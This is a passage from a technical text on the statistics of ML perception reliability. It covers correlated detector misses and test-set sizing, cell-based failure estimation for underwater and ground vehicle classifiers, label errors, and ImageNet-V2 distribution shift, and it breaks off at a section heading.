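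For the sign detector, x is the miss probability, 0.1. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, so that λ = 0.5, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 images is about 1.1 per cent, which is 54 times the target.

Other models include a hidden condition that makes errors more likely while it lasts. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) fitted such models to the errors of software that predicts how other road users will move. On three driving datasets and with two kinds of network, the errors alternated between a low-risk mode and a high-risk mode that persisted for several time steps. Dense traffic and occlusion brought on the high-risk mode. They could plausibly affect a detector too, although the paper studied prediction errors rather than missed objects.

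How long the hidden condition lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that the overall distribution of errors can be the same whether the condition hardly ever changes, switches independently at every step, or behaves in some way between the two. The network that misses 60 per cent of images in hard conditions fails on 0.67 per cent of approaches if those conditions last for a whole approach. If the conditions changed independently from one image to the next, it would fail on only 0.005 per cent, as the binomial formula predicts.

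*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) uses a controlled study to isolate the effect of assuming independence. Its method converts a vision model's predictions about separate features of a scene into a set of possible states of the scene. In the study, a hidden nuisance event made the errors correlated, but the method had the exact error rate for each feature. For the same target probability, the set built by assuming independence was up to 4.6 times as large as the set built from the true joint distribution. The method stayed safe by returning a larger, less precise set, which a fixed rule such as 6 detections out of 12 cannot do.

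A second network is only a partial remedy. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found cases where networks doing the same vision task made correlated errors even with separate training data, architectures and training. Consistency checks have a similar weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that locates the corners of a runway and checks whether their positions fit together. The check becomes less able to detect a fault as the position errors become more correlated, and it cannot detect the fault if they are perfectly correlated.

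Engineers can also work with a range of error probabilities instead of a single one. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model perception with an interval Markov decision process, which gives each change of state a range of probabilities. They then check the model against data and calculate bounds on the safety of the whole system. They tried this on an artificial example and on a standard control problem in which a car must climb a hill, both much simpler than an airport.

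### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai acknowledges that successive images, and therefore successive outputs, are correlated. The paper keeps the binomial formula anyway and gives three reasons:

- The formula serves only to specify the requirements. Engineers must verify all ten of them on correlated data.
- The requirements meet the safety objective by construction, because they come from it mathematically.
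- Random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network gets every image right, and the worst case, in which it gets every image wrong.

The last reason is true, but it does not establish an upper bound on the failure probability. Both networks in the counterexamples also lie between the best and the worst case, and both fail far more often than the binomial formula predicts. For an upper bound, random behaviour would have to be at least as bad as anything the real network might do, which is not the case when misses are correlated.

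The claim about construction holds only under the binomial model. In that model, a miss probability of 0.1 per image implies a failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, but without the model's assumptions the failure probability per sign could be anywhere from zero to 17 per cent.

The distinction between specifying and verifying is still sound. Engineers often set a target with a simplified model and then test the finished product without relying on that model. The network that misses every image on 10 per cent of approaches meets the limits on the miss probability, the generalization error, the false negative rate and the recall, but it violates the requirement that the component's probability of failing to confirm a sign be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Testing that requirement on real sequences would reveal the violation.

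The defence therefore depends on the developer testing the requirement for whole sequences directly. If the developer tested only the network's performance per image and calculated its performance per sequence with the binomial formula, the verification would again rely on the independence assumption. Pai explicitly rules this out, but a reader who takes only the figures of 0.1 and 0.124 from the paper could easily make the mistake.

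### Hoeffding's inequality and 26,393 images

Pai calculates a test set size only for the per-image requirement. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between the limits of 0.1 and 0.124, and the probability that the measured and true miss probabilities differ by more than ε must be at most δ = 0.001.

The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the network misses the sign in test image i and 0 otherwise. Let p be the true miss probability, p̂ the measured share and η the number of test images. A standard proof runs as follows:

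1. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sηε) E[e^(sΣ(Xᵢ − p))].
2. If the images are independent, the expectation on the right is the product of the η separate expectations E[e^(s(Xᵢ − p))].
3. Because each Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, each of these expectations is at most e^(s²/8).
4. The bound is then e^(−sηε + ηs²/8). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2ηε²).
5. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the total is 2e^(−2ηε²).

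Setting this equal to δ and solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

or 26,393 images after rounding up. Independence enters at step 2, and without it the calculation fails. The figure also applies only to images that played no part in training or in choosing the network. For training images, the bound would have to hold for every network that training might have produced, which takes more data.

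The inequality makes no assumption about the value of p, so it has to cover the least favourable one, p = 0.5. For the sign detector, p should be near 0.1. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial distribution as a less pessimistic alternative. With z = 3.29 for a two-sided probability of 0.001, and p at its limit of 0.124, it gives

η ≈ z² p(1 − p) / ε² = 10.83 × 0.1086 / 0.000144 ≈ 8,200

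which is less than a third of the earlier number. The approximation is good with thousands of images and a p of this size. It needs independent images just as much.

A developer could obtain such images by taking one from each of 26,393 approaches, but this would remove all information about clustering. The network that fails on whole approaches and one whose misses are independent would both miss about 10 per cent of these images, so the developer could not tell the two networks apart with any number of single images.

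### How much information correlated images contain

If the test instead includes all 12 images from each approach, the images within an approach count for less than 12 independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short proof of the standard formula. Each of m images contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the number of misses, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size:

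n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 12 images from an approach give as much information about the average as 1.8 independent images. To be as informative as 26,393 independent images, a test set would need about 171,600 images from 14,300 approaches.

More images of the same sign soon stop helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports an extreme example from another field. For its most correlated language model, going from ten to twenty judgements of each item raised the effective sample size per item only from 1.116 to 1.123. Using a faster camera to take more images of the same sign would help similarly little if the misses were as strongly correlated.

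The formula must use the correlation between misses. A network computes a score for each image and reports a sign when the score passes a threshold, and the scores can be more strongly correlated than the misses. In a simulation with 50 groups of four, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that when the correlation between scores was 0.60, the correlation between threshold crossings was 0.32. The 200 values had an effective size of about 102, whereas using the score correlation would have given 71.

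Since ρ is rarely known well, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) considers it safer to count the independent units. Its example has 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6. The formula gives an effective size of 48.4, whereas counting people gives 30. One can also calculate the standard error from the test results, without a separate value for ρ, by adding the products of the deviations within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for questions that come in clusters.

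Hoeffding's inequality also applies to whole approaches. The share of misses in an approach always lies between 0 and 1, so the proof still holds if Xᵢ is that share instead of the result for a single image. With 26,393 independent approaches, the tolerance of 0.012 holds however strongly the images within an approach are correlated.

Mathematicians have also extended the inequality to chains of dependent outcomes. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) states a version for reversible Markov chains that includes the spectral gap γ, which measures how quickly the influence of past outcomes fades. The required number of images becomes ln(2/δ)/(γε²). For the chain with a miss probability of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the gap is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the formula gives about 95,000 images. Part of the increase comes from a looser constant, since the formula gives about 52,800 even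 for independent images.

All these corrections concern the average miss probability, and they do not make the binomial formula a reliable estimate of how often confirmation fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial calculation gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance. The network with 1 per cent of hard approaches has a design effect of just 1.3, yet it fails confirmation about 130 times as often as the binomial formula predicts.

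### Testing complete approaches

A direct test counts the approaches on which the component fails to confirm the sign, rather than individual images. The rule for failure-free tests used for reactor software requires 14,978 independent approaches without a failure, or about 180,000 images, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

| Method | What it tests | Independent units needed |
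|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 0.001 | Miss probability per image | 26,393 images |
| Normal approximation, δ = 0.001 | Miss probability per image | about 8,200 images |
| Failure-free test, 95% confidence | Failure probability per sign | about 15,000 approaches |

The figures use different confidence levels. At 99.9 per cent confidence, which is closer to Pai's δ, the direct test would need about 34,500 approaches. But this test addresses the safety objective itself, and the calculation requires no assumption about the images within an approach.

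A good component could still fail this test. If misses were independent with a probability of 0.1, the component would be four times better than the target, but it would have only about a 47 per cent chance of completing 14,978 approaches without a failure. A developer who wants a better chance of passing has to build a better component or plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

Severe clustering shows up much sooner. The network that fails on 10 per cent of approaches has a 96 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 approaches. For the network that fails on 0.67 per cent, about 450 approaches give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A developer can therefore rule out the worst cases with a modest number of complete approaches before starting the full test.

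The approaches themselves may be correlated. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights, so a developer may be tempted to drive past the same few signs repeatedly. Suppose a component that fails on one approach has a 0.9 probability of failing on the next, because the sign and the weather are the same. In the Klotz model, a component exactly at the target would then pass the test 74 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Reducing this to 5 per cent would take ten times as many approaches.

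Salako and Zhao examine how such doubts affect an assessor's confidence. In their examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that successive tests are positively correlated and a 5 per cent chance that they are negatively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this lowest confidence first rises almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, then reaches a maximum and falls towards zero.

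The fall happens because even a good system, if it sometimes fails and its outcomes are independent, is unlikely to produce a very long clean run. For a bad system with perfectly correlated outcomes, a clean run of any length is almost as likely as a single success. When the clean run is long enough, this pessimistic explanation fits the results best. Allowing for negative correlation makes no noticeable difference.

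The effect depends on the prior beliefs, which in these examples assign zero probability to a system that never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for a fault-free system brings the two confidence levels much closer together. Their model also cannot represent seasonal failures, such as those caused by bad weather on certain routes. Testers of the braking aid would have to account for such failures through their choice of airports, signs and dates.

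## Underwater vehicle perception: estimating the sum when inputs cannot be listed

Autonomous underwater vehicles inspect pipelines, power cables and offshore wind turbines. They have to recognise these objects in camera images to keep a safe distance. As with any image classifier, there are far too many possible inputs to list. Almost every image from a vehicle's camera is also new, so past images do not directly show how likely a particular image is.

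*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small regions, estimates how often inputs fall in each region and how often the classifier is wrong there, and combines the two estimates. Dong and colleagues extended the method and applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

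### Cells with a single correct label

The method starts from the integral form of the failure probability, λ, and splits the input space into m cells that cover it without overlapping. The integral then becomes a sum:

λ = Σ Pᵢ λᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure probability for inputs in that cell. This is the same kind of weighted average as the one for a pedestrian detector by day and by night. It is exact, but Pᵢ and λᵢ are hard to find.

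To measure λᵢ, testers need the correct label for every input they try in the cell. Earlier researchers observed that in several image collections, images with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, a property called r-separation. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value. If this property holds, all inputs in a cell narrower than r have the same label.

Both papers demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens, in which a classifier labels points in a unit square. They estimate r as 0.004013 from the smallest distance between points with different labels. They use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

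This estimate of r tends to be too high, because adding points to a dataset can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged. If the regions of two labels touch, no positive r exists. The method partly allows for this by setting λᵢ to 1 for any cell where two labels appear in the data. Dong and colleagues also suggest monitoring r and redrawing the cells when it changes. Neither measure helps when a cell contains two labels but only one appears in the data.

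### Estimating the operational profile

The cell probabilities come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. For inputs with one dimension, the estimated density is

p̂(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

where X₁ to Xₙ are the recorded inputs, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve) and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. If h is too small, the estimate is a row of spikes at the recorded inputs. If h is too large, it hides real differences between common and rare inputs. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's area gives Pᵢ. On the square, each cell has an area of 0.000016, so a density of 2 gives a probability of 0.000032.

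Density estimation does not require labels, so engineers can use large amounts of raw camera data. However, the data must represent actual use, and training data often do not, because developers collect similar numbers of each kind of object to make the classifier good at all of them. Engineers can instead use simulations, expert judgement and records from earlier products, or update the estimate while the vehicle is working. Dong and colleagues recommend combining such updates with a method that detects sudden changes.

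### Testing inside a cell

If a cell contains labelled data, the testers take its label as correct. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points in it and take the most common answer as correct. They then draw more random points and count how often the classifier gives a different answer.

The vote relies on the classifier's own labels, so if the classifier gives the same wrong label to every point in an empty cell, the method records a failure probability of 0 when the true value is 1. Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier is better than random guessing in every cell, which they call a strong assumption. With two labels, this assumption makes the vote correct apart from sampling error, but with more labels the vote can still be wrong. With six kinds of object, for example, random guessing is right about 17 per cent of the time. A classifier that is right on 30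 per cent of a cell and gives the same wrong label on the other 70 per cent beats guessing, but the wrong label wins the vote, and the method records a failure probability of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

Simple random sampling also becomes slow when errors within a cell are rare. For image data, both papers use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an error with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 trials per step, splitting takes 6,000 trials, whereas simple sampling needs about a million to see one error.

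Dong and colleagues report a failure probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a region around one handwritten digit. This number depends heavily on their assumption that all inputs in a cell are equally likely. In reality, similar images differ because of lighting, movement and the camera, which do not change every pixel independently.

### The confidence bound

Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the products gives the estimate of λ. Its variance comes from the uncertainty in both:

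V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Pᵢ] + E[Pᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Pᵢ] V[λᵢ])

E stands for an estimated value and V for its variance. Assuming a normal distribution, the 97.5 per cent upper confidence bound on λ is E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ].

The published bounds do not fit this formula. For the Siemens points, both papers give an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.004899. The square root of that variance is 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.0088. Adding 1.96 times the variance, rather than 1.96 times its square root, to the estimate gives the published bound. Either the papers mislabel standard deviations as variances, or their bounds are far too tight.

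The variance formula also assumes that the errors in all the estimates are independent, which Zhao and colleagues concede is "hard to justify in practice". One reason is that the density estimate has a bandwidth of 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells get their probabilities from almost the same data. If 100 neighbouring cells had identical errors, the standard deviation of their sum would be ten times as large as the formula gives.

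### From cells to compressed images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can test every cell in a space of images. The researchers instead use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network compresses an image into a few numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from them. They use 8 numbers for each MNIST image of a handwritten digit and 16 for each CIFAR-10 image. Estimating a density in 8 or 16 dimensions is still hard, but more realistic than in thousands.

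Errors still have to be measured on full images. Dong and colleagues reconstruct an image from its compressed form and test the classifier on random variations within a set distance of it. This set of variations is called a ball. They pick k balls at random from those around the recorded images and calculate

λ ≈ Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated density at ball i.

This formula seems to count the input distribution twice. If the recorded images represent actual use, common scenes already supply more of the balls, and the weights then increase their share again. Suppose 90 of 100 images show a common scene, with a failure probability of 1 per cent, and 10 show a rare scene, with a failure probability of 20 per cent. A plain average over the 100 balls gives the true average, 2.9 per cent. If the density is nine times as high at the common scene as at the rare one, the weighted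 formula gives only 1.2 per cent. The weights would be correct if the balls were spread evenly over the input space.

The table compares the results with ordinary test errors. Adversarial training means training on images that someone has deliberately altered to mislead the classifier.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimate of λ, Zhao and colleagues | Estimate of λ, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
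| Siemens points | 0.018 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse artificial points | 0.080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense artificial points | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST, normal training | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.021 | – | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.085 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.163 | – | 0.097 |

For the points, the gap between the test error and the average failure rate of the cells is more likely to come from the vote in empty cells than from the robustness of the classifier, which is Dong and colleagues' explanation. If the test points come from the input distribution, the test error estimates λ directly, so the two figures should agree. The gap is also largest for the sparse points, where the classifier supplies its own labels most often, and smallest for the dense ones.

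For MNIST, the two versions of the method give estimates that differ by a factor of about 77, although the classifiers have the same training and test errors. Choices within the method, such as the size of the regions and the weights, can therefore affect the estimate more than the classifier does. The later estimate used 70,000 balls, as many as there are images in MNIST, including the 60,000 used for training.

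On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds, so the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite order. Which classifier is better depends on whether the vehicle's camera will produce images like those in the test set or images with the random pixel changes that the method adds.

### The vehicle case studies

Dong and colleagues began with a hazard analysis, in which a wrong label could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. They drew a partial fault tree from misclassification to the loss of a safe distance. Unlike Pai, who derived a numerical target for the braking aid, they did not derive one for the classifier. They suggested using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but noted a lack of data on that performance.

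The safety argument counts one input per object, the image in which the object first comes into view. This avoids much of the correlation between successive images. The argument covers only whether the classifier names the object correctly, and leaves to later work the tasks of locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it.

The vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, whose YOLOv3 object detector had to recognise a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. The training images came from a large simulated pool, and the test missions were in a simulated wave tank. The researchers compressed each image to 8 numbers and used balls with a radius of 0.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius lets every value change by about 15 of its 255 steps. They also removed images that showed several objects, which simplified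 the labels but changed the input distribution.

The paper compares normal and adversarial training. Adversarial training improved the estimated failure probability but made the detector less accurate on test images. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects, fell from 0.917 to 0.854, and for the docking cage alone it fell from 0.91 to 0.71. The paper plots the estimates for the vehicle as curves, which settle as the number of tested balls grows, but does not compare them with an acceptable value.

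The ground vehicle, a Jackal robot, had to recognise five traffic signs in a physical environment. Adversarial training reduced the classifier's mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the classifier less reliable.

These studies show that engineers can carry out the method on a real vehicle, but not that its estimates are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with the error rate in a large, independently labelled sample from the same missions. Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison for CORONET, a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, and their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. But CORONET is a decision tree with only 11 inputs, so this agreement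 is little evidence that the method is accurate for images.

### Random sampling from operational data

A much simpler way to estimate λ is to have people label n random images from the vehicle's missions and count the classifier's errors. This method does not require estimating the input distribution.

With n independent draws, the variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ)/n. This does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a sample of 500 images is as informative as a sample of 500 points on a square. Zhao and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they object that conventional statistics needs large samples because there are so many possible images. It needs them when the failure probability is small. The main advantage of the cell method is that it needs fewer human labels, but it requires assumptions about the cells.

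Testers can also label fewer images by oversampling those on which they expect errors, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier reports high confidence for 90 per cent of operational images and low confidence for the other 10 per cent. It is wrong on 0.2 per cent of the high-confidence images and 20 per cent of the low-confidence ones, so λ = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0218.

The testers can afford 500 labels and choose 250 images at random from each group. They find 1 error among the confident images and 50 among the unsure ones. The raw error rate of 10.2 per cent is far too high because unsure images make up half of the sample. To correct it, they weight each image by its group's share in use divided by its share in the sample:

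- Confident images: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8
- Unsure images: 0.1/0.5 = 0.2

The corrected estimate is (1 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/500 = 0.0236, close to the true value. Its standard error is about 0.0036, compared with 0.0065 for 500 images chosen purely at random. Random sampling would need about 1,660 labels to be as precise.

Sampling too heavily from likely errors makes the estimate less precise. With 490 unsure images and only 10 confident ones, the standard error rises to about 0.013, twice that of random sampling, because a single error among the confident images would carry a weight of 45. Even if the classifier's confidence is inaccurate, the estimate stays correct on average as long as testers know each group's share in use and sample randomly within it. Dong and colleagues cite a method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) that uses clues to likely misclassifications and still gives an unbiased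 estimate.

### Conformal prediction and binomial bounds

Conformal prediction is another way to attach a guarantee to a classifier. It outputs a set of labels, rather than a single label, that contains the correct one with a stated probability. It chooses these labels by comparing each new case with a separate calibration set. The data must be independent and come from one distribution, which can have any shape.

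Some researchers have used training-conditional conformal prediction to certify the safety of control systems. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that the method's guarantee does not bound a failure probability. Their example uses two calibration trials. With a suitable setting, the method predicts "success or failure" if both trials failed and "success" otherwise. For any value E, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E², the trials produce a prediction that is correct at least a fraction 1 − E of the time.

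Suppose the true failure probability is 0.6 and E is 0.5. The prediction "success" is then right only 40 per cent of the time, below the required 50 per cent. But both trials fail with probability 0.36, and the method then predicts "success or failure", which is always right. Since 0.36 is more than E² = 0.25, the theorem holds, but only because the method sometimes makes a prediction that contains no information. An engineer who saw one success and one failure would get the prediction "success" and might wrongly read the theorem as a guarantee that the failure probability is at most 0.5.

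Coppola and Mazo instead recommend established confidence intervals for a binomial proportion, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value with at least the stated confidence, whatever that value is. For 11 errors in 500 random images, its one-sided upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3.6 per cent.

Their objection is slightly overstated, because an assessor can turn the conformal guarantee into a valid test by fixing E and the tolerated number of failures in advance, and making no claim if more failures occur. With E = 0.001, no tolerated failures and 2,995 trials, the chance of wrongly claiming that the failure probability is at most E is no more than 5 per cent. But this is the same as the failure-free test for reactor software, so conformal prediction adds nothing to it.

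### Wrong labels in the test set

All these estimates need an oracle, a source of correct outputs, and the people who label images make mistakes. For a classifier with two labels, let e be the share of wrong labels in the test set. The measured error rate is

measured error = λ + e − 2 Pr(both wrong)

The last term accounts for cases where the classifier and the label are both wrong. They then agree, so the test counts the answer as correct. The measured error can therefore differ from λ by up to e in either direction.

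Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and the classifier and the labels are each wrong on 100 of them.

| Images on which both are wrong | Apparent errors | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent mistakes) | 198 | 1.98% |
| 50 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The true failure probability is 1 per cent in every row. The measured error in the second row matches it only by coincidence, since half of the apparent errors are labelling mistakes. People and classifiers could plausibly make the same mistakes under water, where murky images can mislead both.

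Label errors matter most when the target failure probability is low. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect classifier has only a 5 per cent chance of showing no apparent failures on 3,000 test images. If a classifier with a failure probability of 0.001 is tested on images with 1 per cent wrong labels, and the mistakes are independent, its measured error is about 0.011, eleven times the true value.

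When the mistakes are independent and e is known, testers can correct the result with λ = (measured error − e)/(1 − 2e). This correction is very sensitive to e. A measured error of 3 per cent gives λ ≈ 1.0 per cent if 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, but only about 0.5 per cent if 2.5 per cent are wrong.

Rechecking the labels is safer, but testers often look only at the images where the classifier and the label disagree. In the second row of the table, checking only those images would remove the 50 labelling mistakes that counted against the classifier and leave the 50 shared mistakes undiscovered. The estimate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, half the true value. To find shared mistakes, testers also have to check a random sample of the 9,900 images on which the two agree. A sample of 600 would contain about three shared mistakes.

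## Image classifiers tested again on new images: what happens when the input distribution changes

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". For more than a decade, researchers have compared image classifiers by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. One minus this accuracy estimates the failure probability, but only for images like those in the validation set. In 2019, a team at UC Berkeley tested whether the estimate holds for new images collected in the same way.

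### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for images of each class from about the same years as the originals. They then showed these images in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who picked every image that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is the image's selection frequency.

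The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for old and new images in the same way. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution of the originals. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNet-V2.

Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's error rate rose from 17.1 to 27.8 per cent. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images the 95 per cent confidence interval extends only about 1 percentage point either side of the measured rate.

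Another possible cause is tuning. Researchers choose between models by their scores on the same validation images, so published models may suit those images better than others from the same source. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas tuning should have made them lose more, because they had more opportunity for it. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of tuning that affects every model equally, but they considered a difference between the two distributions more likely.

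They supported this with two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr images.

| Choice of images in each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though the researchers had checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabeled images.

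### A bias in the matching

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it was harder, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. The makers of ImageNet had already removed most of the confusing images, but the new Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr image that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely to have a score above its true selection frequency than an ImageNet image with the same score.

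Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times. These coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

In a simple version of their model, the true selection frequency s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr images and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for ImageNet images. If n workers rate each image, the matched set has the distribution

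n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the second term has a weight of 29 per cent, as if more than a quarter of the set came unfiltered from Flickr. With 40 workers, the weight falls to 9 per cent.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. When they reweighted the new images to match the originals on this measure, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Modelling the remaining noise in the measurements reduced it further, to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.1 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the evidence that later models lost less accuracy.

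Part of the remaining gap may come from changed standards. Workers had approved the original images both when ImageNet was built and again in 2019, but had approved the new ones only in 2019.

The classifiers do have a higher error rate on ImageNet-V2, but according to the reanalysis, most of the increase comes from a difference between the two sets that the researchers had tried to remove.

### Classifiers of 2025 and 2026

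Newer classifiers still do worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for several large image models, each with a simple classifier added on top and trained on ImageNet. The table compares three of these models with two from the 2019 study.

| Classifier | Error, original images | Error, ImageNet-V2 | Increase | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 points | 0.31 |
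| PNASNet (best in 2019) | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 points | 0.36 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 7.0 points | 0.30 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 18.4% | 7.5 points | 0.33 |
| Perception Encoder | 10.7% | 18.4% | 7.7 points | 0.34 |

The newer models' failure probability rises by fewer percentage points than in 2019, but the relative increase is still 60 to 72 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for PNASNet.

The last column uses an illustrative model from Recht and colleagues. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

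Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy, known as the probit, falls by the same amount for every classifier. The observed shifts are indeed close to each other. A better classifier loses fewer points mainly because fewer images are near the limit of its skill, so the smaller losses are little evidence that newer models cope better with the change itself.

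*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers under gradually increasing changes to images. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on unchanged images explained this advantage. Progress on familiar distortions may not carry over to new ones. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that models increasingly handle the distortions in an older test, ImageNet-C, but score much lower on a new set. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), blurring that imitates frosted glass reduced one model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4 per cent.

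Some measured errors are mistakes in the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. With the new labels, and without the images that belong to no ImageNet class, the error rate of GPT-5.4 fell from 27.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 8.6 per cent. The new scoring rules are also more lenient, because they accept any valid label when an image shows several objects.

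An earlier study of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), reported a gain of 10.8 points for one model. Up to 4.3 of those points could come from the scoring rule, which counted any answer as correct for the 4.3 per cent of images without a valid class.

Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong. They looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model give the same answer. These shared answers differ from the corrected labels on ImageNet 4.74 per cent of the time, and from the original labels on ImageNet-V2 11.15 per cent of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference between these rates to wrong labels, assuming that the two models are as accurate on the new images as on the old ones. If the new images are harder, some of the 436 cases are the models'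 mistakes, and the figure is not a lower bound.

### One model, many failure probabilities

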